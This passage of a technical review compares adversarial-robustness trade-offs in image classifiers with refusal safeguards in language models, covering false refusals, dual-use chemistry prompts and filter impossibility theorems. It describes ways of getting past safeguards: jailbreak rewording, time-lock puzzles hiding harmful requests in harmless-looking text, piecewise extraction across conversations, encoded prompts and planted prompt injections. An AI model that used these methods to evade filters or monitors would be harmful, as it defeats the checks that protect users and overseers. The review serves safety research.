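A weak enough attack can make the less robust of two settings look more robust. Under Zhang and colleagues' version of the C&W attack, the network with a weight of 1 had 84.03% robust accuracy and the one with a weight of 6 had 81.24%. The attack changed so few correct answers that the network with higher clean accuracy also had higher robust accuracy.

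TRADES can also produce networks that are much less robust than they seem. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random starting points. One had 24.41% robust accuracy under a ten-step search and 20.27% under AutoAttack, which is a normal difference. Another had 28.72% under the ten-step search but 10.42% under AutoAttack. The second network's loss was so jagged that following its slope rarely led to a harmful change, a problem known as gradient masking. Square Attack, a part of AutoAttack that doesn't use the slope, cut this network's accuracy to 12.15%.

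Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under the ten-step search was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The problem was most common at low weights and on datasets with more classes:

| Trade-off weight | Unstable runs, CIFAR-10 | Unstable runs, CIFAR-100 | Unstable runs, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
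| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Smaller batches and larger weight updates also made the problem more common. Li and colleagues trace it to the consistency term. Training can reduce this term by making the network's answers stable, but also by making the search for harmful changes fail, and training has no other check. In unstable runs, accuracy on the altered training pictures sometimes rose above accuracy on the originals, a sign that the search had stopped working.

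To fix this, after each pass through the data they measured how well the search was working and, if it was working badly, added random noise to the images in the next ten batches. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% in the unstable runs to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs.

In another set of CIFAR-100 runs, with adjustments that shrank over time, the ten-step search overestimated robust accuracy by enough to hide the trade-off. As the weight rose from 1 to 3 to 6, average clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.6% to 55.7%. Robust accuracy under the ten-step search barely changed, at 28.8%, 28.5% and 29.4%, so a designer relying on it would have concluded that the lowest weight was best. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.8%, 22.9% and 24.4%.

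Li and colleagues found that instability was rare on CIFAR-10, but they tested no weight below 1 and used batches of 256, twice the size Zhang and colleagues used. The results for weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are therefore the least certain in the 2019 table. If the weak attack overstated robustness more at a weight of 0.1 than at 1, then raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 improved robust accuracy by more than the table shows, and each point gained lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.24 points.

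### Mixing two classifiers after training

A designer can also set the balance after training, by running an ordinary classifier and a robust one on the same picture and averaging their probabilities. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, used the rule

p_mix = (1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_robust

where α, between 0 and 1, is the robust classifier's share of the vote. An attacker can make the ordinary classifier completely confident in a wrong answer, which adds up to 1 − α to that answer. To outvote it, the robust classifier must prefer the right answer by a margin of at least (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.75, this margin is one third. At α = 0.5 it is 1, which means complete certainty, and below 0.5 no margin is large enough.

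At α = 0.75, the mix can classify an attacked image of a cat correctly even when the ordinary classifier is fooled. If the ordinary classifier gives "dog" 100%, and the robust one gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%, the mix gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 40%. The mix can also correct the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images. If the robust classifier gives a clean image of a cat 45% for "dog" and 35% for "cat", while the ordinary one gives "cat" 98% and "dog" 1%, the mix gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 34%.

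Mixing works if the robust classifier is confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong on clean pictures. Bai and colleagues measured this on a robust ResNet-18. The gap between its top two probabilities averaged 0.77 on attacked pictures it labelled correctly and 0.43 on clean pictures it got wrong.

They compared this method with TRADES by mixing two WRN-34-10 networks, trained with TRADES weights of 0 and 6. Changing α traced a curve with the same ends as the TRADES curve but well above it in the middle. One point had about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 88.64% and 49.14% for TRADES with a weight of 1. Moving along the mixing curve required no further training.

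Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with a small extra network that chooses α for each picture, partly by detecting signs of an attack. If pictures of different classes are never within the attacker's reach of each other, some rule for choosing α makes the mix correct whenever either classifier is correct. The proof doesn't show how to find that rule.

The extra network was much weaker against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-100, a version trained on a simple attack had 40.0% robust accuracy under that attack and 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training it on parts of AutoAttack raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 32.9%. The robust classifier alone had 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 80.9% with the extra network.

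*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dropped the extra network. It passes the robust classifier's scores through a formula with three adjustable numbers, which makes confident answers more confident and unsure ones less confident, and it uses only the ordinary classifier's top answer. The designer chooses how much of the robust classifier's robust accuracy to keep (98.5% in the CIFAR experiments), and a short search finds α and the three numbers. The table gives clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack or, for the mix, a version adapted to it. The ordinary classifiers had 0% robust accuracy.

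| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Mixed, clean | Robust, under attack | Mixed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

Giving up one point of robust accuracy recovered about nine points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, where the robust classifier had less clean accuracy to recover. The attack had to be adapted because the formula interferes with attacks that follow the slope. Without the adaptation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 would have measured 42.97% instead of 41.80%.

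Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary model among CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ limit, 4.27 points. That figure is based on the 95.23% clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing, and MixedNUTS's own gap is 4.31 points. The mixed classifiers are still 3.3 to 8.3 points less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary classifiers inside them.

Part of the gain over the robust classifier also comes from the ordinary network's extra training pictures. A mixed classifier has to run both networks for every picture, which on CIFAR-10 takes about 25% more computation than running the robust network alone. To test whether size explained the gain, Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network as large as the mix, and it did no better than the smaller one. They suspected that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so a single network might still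 match the mix.

### Choosing a setting

The exchange rate lets a designer choose a weight by comparing the cost of ordinary mistakes with the cost of successful attacks. Suppose that attackers alter a share q of the inputs and that a mistake on one of these costs c times as much as a mistake on an ordinary input. Raising the weight is worthwhile as long as

clean points lost per robust point gained < c · q / (1 − q)

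If all mistakes are equally harmful, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10 is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 19% of inputs, and raising it from 1 to 5 only if they alter more than about 47%. If they alter 5% of inputs but each successful attack is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the designer should accept a loss of at most 1.05 points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained. The designer should then stop at a weight of about 3, because raising it to 4 loses about 1.6 clean points per robust point.

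The calculation depends on measuring robust accuracy with the strongest available attack, since a weak one can make a low weight on robustness seem to sacrifice little robust accuracy. It also depends on a guess about how often attackers will appear. If that guess is wrong, changing the balance in TRADES requires training a new network, whereas a designer who mixes two classifiers can change α, much as a chatbot operator can change the threshold at which a separate classifier blocks a request.

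The loss of 0.89 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained applies only to the network, data and method that produced the curve. Before accepting that loss, a designer should check whether a larger network, more data or a mixed classifier gives the same robustness with a smaller loss, as all three did on CIFAR-10.

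## The argument from image classifiers to refusals

The loss of accuracy in robust image classifiers is a precedent for refusals only if its cause would also affect a safeguard. The strongest version of the argument names that cause and applies it to prompts:

1. Image classifiers that withstand attacks label ordinary pictures less accurately than classifiers trained normally.
2. They lose accuracy because an attacker can erase some of the cues that separate the classes, so a robust classifier has to do without those cues on every picture, attacked or not.
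3. A safeguard that refuses or allows a request is classifying it as harmful or harmless, and people who want harmful answers attack that classification.
4. A jailbreak writer can erase cues that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still get the harmful answer.
5. Therefore a safeguard that withstands jailbreaks has to do without those cues, and must refuse more harmless requests than a safeguard that relies on them.

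Robust classifiers lose clean accuracy, although the gap has narrowed. The explanation in premise 2 is less secure. It holds exactly for the artificial data in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, but erased cues cannot explain all of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. There, pictures of different classes lie much further apart than an attacker can move them, and extra training pictures removed about two fifths of the loss. To test the explanation on photographs, researchers would need to know how accurate a classifier could be using only the cues that survive an attack. Existing robust classifiers give only a lower limit on that accuracy.

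Even a complete explanation of the image results would not show that jailbreak writers can do the same to prompts, so premises 3 and 4 need evidence from language models.

### What researchers have taken from vision

Several researchers have applied work on adversarial images to language models. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) started from Mądry's min-max problem and changed the perturbation set and the attacker's goal. Words can't be altered by small amounts as colour values can, so attacks on text often append a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the prompt. Searching through all such strings during training is very slow. Xhonneux and colleagues instead altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, by up to a fixed distance. Their attack looks for the change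 that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, whereas the usual attack in adversarial training accepts any wrong label.

Xhonneux and colleagues' first training method raises the probability of a safe reply to an attacked harmful prompt, lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and trains the model to answer ordinary requests. Mazeika and colleagues, who proposed this combination, had found that training on ordinary requests was necessary because the model could otherwise learn to refuse every prompt, much as small image classifiers had learned to give every picture the same label. Xhonneux and colleagues describe their results as a robustness–utility trade-off, but they expect that a more thorough search over training settings might improve it.

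Robey's dissertation moves from adversarial images to jailbreaks and proposes new attacks and defences for language models. Rando, Schwinn and their colleagues took mainly a warning about weak evaluations from the image research. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) cites the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues but distinguishes it from its own subject, a long series of safety checks. These works borrow mostly methods and cautions, so the prediction that false refusals must rise needs a separate argument.

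### Refusal as a classification

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, describe refusals as premise 3 requires. They propose that a language model has a safety decision boundary, with jailbreaks being harmful prompts that end up on the safe side and false refusals being harmless prompts on the unsafe side. To look for this boundary, they recorded several models' internal states at the last token of each prompt and reduced them to two dimensions. Harmless prompts, harmful prompts and the hard prompts from OR-Bench formed separate clusters, and the OR-Bench prompts often lay near the boundary.

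This supports the comparison with image classifiers, but it also suggests that false refusals may be avoidable. If a model already represents harmful prompts and wrongly refused ones differently, moving the refusal boundary could remove many false refusals without letting through more of the harmful prompts.

A refusal also depends on more than recognising harm. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) looked for changes to a harmful prompt that make a model answer instead of refusing, even though it still interprets the prompt as harmful. In tests with five models and five kinds of jailbreak, such changes accounted for most of the shift from refusing to answering. The result depends on how they defined the model's interpretation of harm, which they inferred from its response to the original, undisguised prompt. If the result holds, many jailbreaks stop a model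 from refusing prompts it still recognises as harmful. Fixing this would not require the model to refuse anything it regards as harmless.

Premise 3 therefore needs evidence about what a successful jailbreak changes. The argument applies if the model no longer detects that the request is harmful. If the model detects this and answers anyway, the image results are weak evidence of how much performance would be lost by fixing the problem.

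### The overlap bound

The argument has an exact counterpart in statistics. Let B be the distribution of harmless prompts. Let H\* be the distribution of harmful prompts after attackers have rewritten them to look as harmless as possible while still asking for the same thing. A safeguard refuses each prompt x with some probability r(x) between 0 and 1. Its two error rates are

false-refusal rate = Σ B(x) · r(x)

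missed-harm rate = Σ H\*(x) · (1 − r(x)) = 1 − Σ H\*(x) · r(x)

where each sum runs over all possible prompts. Adding them gives

false-refusal rate + missed-harm rate = 1 − Σ r(x) · [ H\*(x) − B(x) ]

The safeguard's designer wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible. Prompts that are more common among harmless requests contribute negative terms, so leaving them out can only raise the sum. For the remaining prompts, r(x) is at most 1. Therefore

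Σ r(x) · [ H\*(x) − B(x) ] ≤ Σ over prompts with H\*(x) > B(x) of [ H\*(x) − B(x) ]

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(H\*, B). It is usually defined as half the sum of all the absolute differences |H\*(x) − B(x)|. The two definitions agree because each distribution adds up to 1, so H\* exceeds B on some prompts by exactly as much in total as B exceeds H\* on the others. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. Substituting it gives

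false-refusal rate + missed-harm rate ≥ 1 − TV(H\*, B)

This is a standard bound from statistics, applied here to refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the same step to bound how much safety training can change a model's average score on harmless prompts. 1 − TV(H\*, B) is the overlap between the two distributions. A safeguard achieves the bound if it refuses exactly those prompts that are more common in H\*, the rewritten harmful requests, than in B. For any other balance of the two errors, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing shows that the best safeguard refuses prompts in order of the ratio H\*(x)/B(x), starting with the highest.

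If the overlap is 10%, a safeguard that misses 2% of harmful requests must refuse at least 8% of harmless ones. This bound holds for a safeguard of any size with any amount of training data, so any loss it implies is inherent.

Overlap between harmful and harmless requests creates a trade-off between the two errors, but robustness worsens it only if attackers can increase the overlap by rewriting harmful requests. Suppose harmful requests overlap with harmless ones by 1% in their original wording and by 10% once rewritten. The lowest possible sum of the two error rates then rises by nine percentage points when the safeguard must handle rewritten requests. If attackers cannot increase the overlap, the bound gives no reason to expect a more robust safeguard to refuse more.

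The bound also assumes that the safeguard uses only the prompt. If it uses other information that helps distinguish harmful users from harmless ones, such as earlier messages or a verified profession, that information has to be included in x, and may reduce the overlap.

### Dual-use chemistry questions

The overlap between harmless and harmful prompts can be tiny across all traffic but large for one group of users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless prompts a day, of which 1% are about chemistry. One in ten of the chemistry prompts, or 0.1% of all traffic, has dual-use wording, which suits both legitimate and harmful purposes. Attackers can always use that wording, and nothing else distinguishes their requests from the harmless ones.

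Since the safeguard cannot tell the two groups apart, it refuses the same share of both. To stop 95% of the attackers, it has to refuse 950 of the 1,000 harmless dual-use prompts. The cost depends on which harmless prompts count:

| Harmless prompts counted | Number per day | Overlap with attackers' prompts | False refusals when 95% of attacks are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.095% |
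| Chemistry prompts | 10,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Dual-use chemistry prompts | 1,000 | 100% | 95% |

If each user sends one prompt, the safeguard turns away 0.095% of all users but 9.5% of chemistry users. An operator who measures false refusals across all traffic would see a very low rate, even though a chemistry teacher might find the chatbot useless. A test made up of harmless prompts that look suspicious would better reflect the teacher's experience.

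The result changes little if attackers can disguise only half of the harmful requests in dual-use wording and the safeguard catches all the others. To miss no more than 5% of all harmful requests, the safeguard can let through a tenth of the dual-use prompts, so it still refuses 9% of chemistry prompts. If only 5% of harmful requests fit the wording, it need not refuse any dual-use prompts. The number of harmless prompts refused therefore depends on how many harmful requests still work when reworded in ordinary language, as well as on how many harmless users write that way.

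### Evidence on the overlap

Premise 4 requires evidence that effective jailbreaks overlap with prompts that harmless users actually send. Any jailbreak detector can test this, because the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates is an upper limit on the overlap. If both rates are low, the overlap is small for the attacks tested. Otherwise, the overlap may still be small, because a better detector may exist.

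*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a detector that fired on all the jailbroken harmful prompts and on none of 100 harmless prompts with suspicious wording. The system intervened in the model to reduce the attack's success only when the detector fired, so the false-refusal rate stayed at 32% for the language model RWKV-6 and 3% for Zamba2. The cues separating harmful from harmless prompts evidently survived those jailbreaks. However, because the test included only 100 harmless prompts, the detector's true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. The result also limits the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts only for the jailbreaks tested, and attackers who design prompts to evade this detector might increase it.

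Encoded prompts give some evidence in the other direction. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared refusals of plain prompts with refusals of encoded versions of the same prompts. All four models refused 91% to 99% of the encoded harmful prompts, but encoding also raised refusals of harmless prompts by 89 percentage points in one model and by 34 points in another, which already refused 45% of them in plain text. The encoding may have made it harder for the models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Alternatively, refusals of harmful prompts may have reached a ceiling while refusals of harmless ones caught up. The experiments could not separate these explanations, though a signal of harm that worked on plain prompts worked less well on encoded ones.

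Even if encoding erases the cues, it may not cause many false refusals in everyday use. Few harmless users encode their questions, so a safeguard could refuse every encoded prompt without affecting most of them. An attacker increases the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts only by writing the way harmless users write.

A model's refusals might also fail to reflect cues in its internal state. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares refusals with monitors that read the model's internal state. When each monitor was set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, the monitors caught no more harmful prompts than the refusals did. This may mean that the internal state contains few useful cues beyond those the refusals already reflect, but the monitors and the refusals depend on the same model and could miss the same cues.

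### Refusing when in doubt

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Image researchers had hoped that detection would be much easier. A designer might similarly hope to avoid the problem by refusing any prompt that looks tampered with, without working out what the user is asking for.

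In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It succeeds on a picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the altered version. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

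1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved a cat picture by at most ε/2, and the detector succeeds on the original. The search in step 2 must find an image that the detector accepts, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector labels it "cat". The classifier is therefore right whenever the detector succeeds. The classifier needs no additional training data, but it is impractical because the search is intractable for a neural network.

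Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into an equally impractical detector for changes of ε. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Allowing rejection therefore roughly doubles the size of the attack a system can withstand, but has little other benefit unless the extra computation matters.

The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, including impractical ones, so its trade-off carries over to detectors, which can refuse an input when in doubt. Tramèr states that it carries over for attacks half the original size, but his theorem supports this for attacks twice the size. Refusing therefore does not remove the trade-off in the setting Tsipras and colleagues studied, because it returns when attacks are twice as large.

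He then used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The results reported for twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against changes with an ℓ2 size of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that size. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

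The theorem does not transfer directly to prompts. Its proof needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr notes that even stickers placed on pictures lack such a measure, and there is no agreed one for rewritten prompts. A refusal also differs from a classifier's rejection of a picture because it is the correct response to a harmful prompt. Refusing a harmless prompt is similar to rejecting a picture, since both deny the user an answer.

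### Limits on perfect filtering

Some theorems about language models are stronger than the overlap bound in one respect, because they rule out perfect safeguards altogether. But they don't give a rate of false refusals. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with filters that judge programs. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no algorithm can decide from the text of every possible program whether it will behave in a forbidden way. A filter that has to judge programs by what they do will therefore sometimes fail, assuming that programs can be of any length and computers have unlimited memory.

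Their second theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, such as shifting each letter three places along the alphabet, and that the user may know how to undo it. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is forbidden too. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so the permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise, and the filter has to forbid it as well. A consistent filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

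This apparent case of extreme over-refusal comes from treating every text that could be a code as forbidden, though hardly anyone who receives a cake recipe is decoding it. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem does not cover a filter that sees both the prompt and the output, and that they did not consider methods that read the model's internal state.

They describe a practical attack that needs no forbidden output. A user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them. In the extreme case, a model limited to two answers can still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, and 100 characters at eight bits each would take 800 questions. The attack is limited because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Where it works, harmless users might request the same pieces, so the overlap is high and blocking the pieces means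 refusing those users.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists only when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still rarely err in practice. For any pattern of use, some finite list of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of the model's outputs. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on that list never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues proved that such a filter exists, though no single method can construct one for every list. Their policy labels each text as forbidden or permitted regardless of who asks, so it excludes the overlap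 that dual-use requests create. They also note that a low average error does not protect against an adversary, who will look for the texts that the filter gets wrong.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) presents a statistical theorem that jailbreaks are unavoidable, assuming that a model produces meaningful answers and that the possible harmful answers are numerous relative to the safe ones. Like the computability results, the theorem concerns whether a safeguard can fail and sets no minimum on how many harmless requests the safeguard must refuse.

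### Harmful prompts hidden in harmless text

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, came closer to proving premise 4. They constructed harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from harmless ones. The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to set but takes a fixed, long time to solve.

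The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that anyone else can find only by solving a puzzle. A language model writes ordinary text by making random choices among likely next words. The attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random, so the resulting text reads like a harmless prompt. The target model recovers the choices from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle.

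Such a filter effectively cannot tell the hidden harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even though their distributions may differ in ways that a slower filter could find. If it passes 99% of the harmless prompts, it also passes about 99% of the hidden harmful ones. Its error rates on the two groups therefore add up to about 1, as they would if the distributions overlapped completely.

The theorem assumes that harmless prompts vary widely, that the filter is much faster than the model, that time-lock puzzles are secure, and that the model is built to decode the hidden message. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They also prove that filters on a model's outputs can fail, using an artificial definition of harmful outputs. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*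 (2026) extends this work to systems that combine safety training with filters of limited computing power.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, so judgment has to be part of the model. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a robust model must refuse more. It also doesn't rule out a safeguard that reads the model's internal state or uses as much computation as the model does.

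### Limits that include a loss of helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a loss of helpfulness directly. They studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs, for example to make refusals of harmful requests more likely. Let r be the strength of the added vector. They score alignment from −1, when every answer is misaligned, to +1, when every answer is aligned. If the score without steering is B₀, then

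alignment ≥ tanh( a·r + arctanh B₀ )

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If that is P₀ without steering, then in the tightest version of their bound,

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / [ P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + c²r²/2) ]

The constants a and c depend on the model and the vector. For small r, alignment rises in proportion to r and the bound on helpfulness falls in proportion to r², so weak steering can improve alignment substantially while lowering the bound only slightly. Suppose B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 90%, a = 0.5 and c = 0.33, with a and c within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments. At r = 2.5, alignment is at least 0.6 and helpfulness is at most 87%. At r = 10, alignment is almost 1, but helpfulness is at most 58%.

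Experiments with Meta's Llama 2 models followed these curves. At r = 2.5, steering was strong enough to reverse the behaviour Wolf and colleagues targeted, but the models lost little accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

The first formula assumes that the added vector cleanly separates aligned from misaligned answers. The second assumes that the vector acts as random noise on the choice between right and wrong answers to other questions. The loss comes from that noise, not from any similarity between harmful and harmless prompts, and it appears as wrong answers instead of false refusals. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning need not create the same noise, so their result describes an adjustable trade-off in one method, and the loss may depend on that method.

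Chen and colleagues derived a conditional trade-off from the structure of the model. Removing every direction in which a harmful prompt can be shifted towards an answer requires the model's main components to behave in a particular way on harmful prompts. The same components must also produce good answers to harmless prompts. Under smoothness assumptions, their behaviour on one region of inputs determines their behaviour on the surrounding region, so the model cannot meet both requirements exactly if they differ. The proof does not rule out a model that comes close to meeting both, and it does not measure how helpful such a model would be.

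## Where images and prompts differ

In the argument from image classifiers, a prompt corresponds to an image and a jailbreak to an adversarial example. But prompts differ from images in ways that change how much a robust safeguard would burden harmless users. Some of these differences raise the expected burden, others lower it, and one mainly changes how large it looks.

### Attacks on one class only

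An attacker can gain from altering any image, because a cat labelled "truck" and a truck labelled "cat" are both errors. Robey points out that people write jailbreaks, by contrast, only to get answers to harmful requests. Someone with a harmless question has no safeguard to get past. Jailbreaking is therefore a one-sided attack, in which an adversary alters only harmful requests.

Defending against attacks can lead a safeguard to refuse more harmless requests, even when attackers alter only harmful ones. Suppose a safeguard scores each request and refuses those above a cutoff. Harmless requests score −2 on average and harmful ones +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and attackers can lower the score of a harmful request by 1. Without attacks, a safeguard that has to catch 95% of harmful requests can set its cutoff at 0.36, and it refuses 0.9% of harmless requests. With attacks, it has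 to lower the cutoff to −0.64, and it refuses 8.8%. The cutoff depends only on the harmful requests that the safeguard has to catch, so the 8.8% would be the same if attackers could alter harmless requests too.

If the designer counts both kinds of error equally, the safeguard refuses more unaltered harmless requests when attackers can alter only harmful requests than when they can alter both classes. When they can alter both, the effects on the best cutoff cancel, so it stays at 0 and the safeguard refuses 2.3% of unaltered harmless requests. When they can alter only harmful ones, the best cutoff moves to −0.5 and the safeguard refuses 6.7%, even though it makes fewer errors in total.

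Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built a classifier for one-sided attacks such as disguised spam and malware. Its score is a convex function, one that never drops below the straight line touching it at any point. The score therefore cannot fall faster than its slope at the input suggests, and in the simplest version

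guaranteed distance = score / slope

If a malware file has a score of 6 and the slope there is 2, no change smaller than 3 can make the file pass as safe. The guarantee doesn't cover changes that make a safe file look like malware, because a convex score can rise much faster than its slope suggests.

The designer can add a constant τ to every score to catch more malware, but the classifier then mislabels more safe files, and with a large enough τ it flags everything. The one-sided setting therefore still has a trade-off between robustness on one class and clean accuracy on the other. Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods when clean accuracy was equal on both classes, so their main comparisons don't cover filters that must raise very few false alarms.

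A defence may also reduce the quality of harmless answers, because it has to treat every prompt as a possible attack. Robey measured this for SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and returns an answer that matches the majority decision to comply or refuse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence and between 55.1% and 72.6% with it. The loss was smallest with 2% of characters changed and 20 copies, and largest with 5% changed and two copies. The losses come from wrong answers to garbled questions rather than false refusals, and a method that left harmless prompts intact would avoid them.

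Prompt injection is an exception to the one-sided pattern. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for a harmless user, so that user's input is under attack and the safeguard has to check it too. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the company's checks cover files, search results and connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In principle, an attacker could plant text in a document just to make a model refuse to work on it.

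### No limit on rewording

For images, the limit ε is meant to keep the correct label the same, and it gives researchers a common attack to train and test against. Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks have no such limit because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt looks like. Any wording that produces one is therefore a successful attack, whether it is a role-play, a very long text or a string of nonsense.

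Without a limit on how far attackers can change a prompt, nobody can specify the full set of perturbations that adversarial training has to search. Developers train on jailbreaks they already know, or on changes to a model's internal representations, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. Neither covers every rewording that attackers may try next. A guarantee that holds only within a certain distance, like the one from Pfrommer and colleagues, is also of little use if attackers can move any distance from the original prompt.

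Robey's guarantee for SmoothLLM depends on an assumed limit on the attack. It covers attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request, and assumes that the string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. For example, a prompt might have 168 characters, the average in Robey's attacks on Llama 2, with 96 of them in the string. If SmoothLLM randomly replaces 10% of the prompt's characters, or 16, about nine of these fall within the string on average. With k set to 8, the chance that at least eight of the string's characters change is about 80%. When SmoothLLM does this separately to ten copies of the prompt, the chance that at least half of them resist the attack is more than 99%.

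The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that are harder to disrupt. On Vicuna, an open model, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of an attack with appended strings from 58% to 1%. Against an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, the rate fell only from 82% to 47%, because changing a few letters does little to weaken a persuasive paragraph.

The lack of a limit on rewording prompts probably leads to more refusals of harmless requests, because attackers can search all of language for wordings that harmless people also use, and the overlap bound depends on the best ones they find. The overlap may still be small, because a reworded prompt has to make the model produce something harmful, and a safeguard can look for harmful output.

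### Reading the answer

An image classifier can use only the picture, while a safeguard can also check the model's answer and the earlier conversation. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that safeguarding a language model is easier because a safeguard only has to keep certain content, such as instructions for building explosives, from ever appearing, whereas an image classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it. They reply that the same content can take many forms, and that a user can collect it in harmless pieces, as in the attack Glukhov and colleagues described.

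In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to read the answer in context. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past it with answers that looked innocent without the question. A new classifier read each part of the answer together with the conversation. The team set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and asked testers to break them.

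The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, or about 19 and 9 per million. With so few cases, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But attacks that worked on all eight test questions also took longer to find on the new system. The four on the old system took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one on the new system took 100 hours. Reading more of the conversation therefore probably made the safeguard more robust without making it refuse more.

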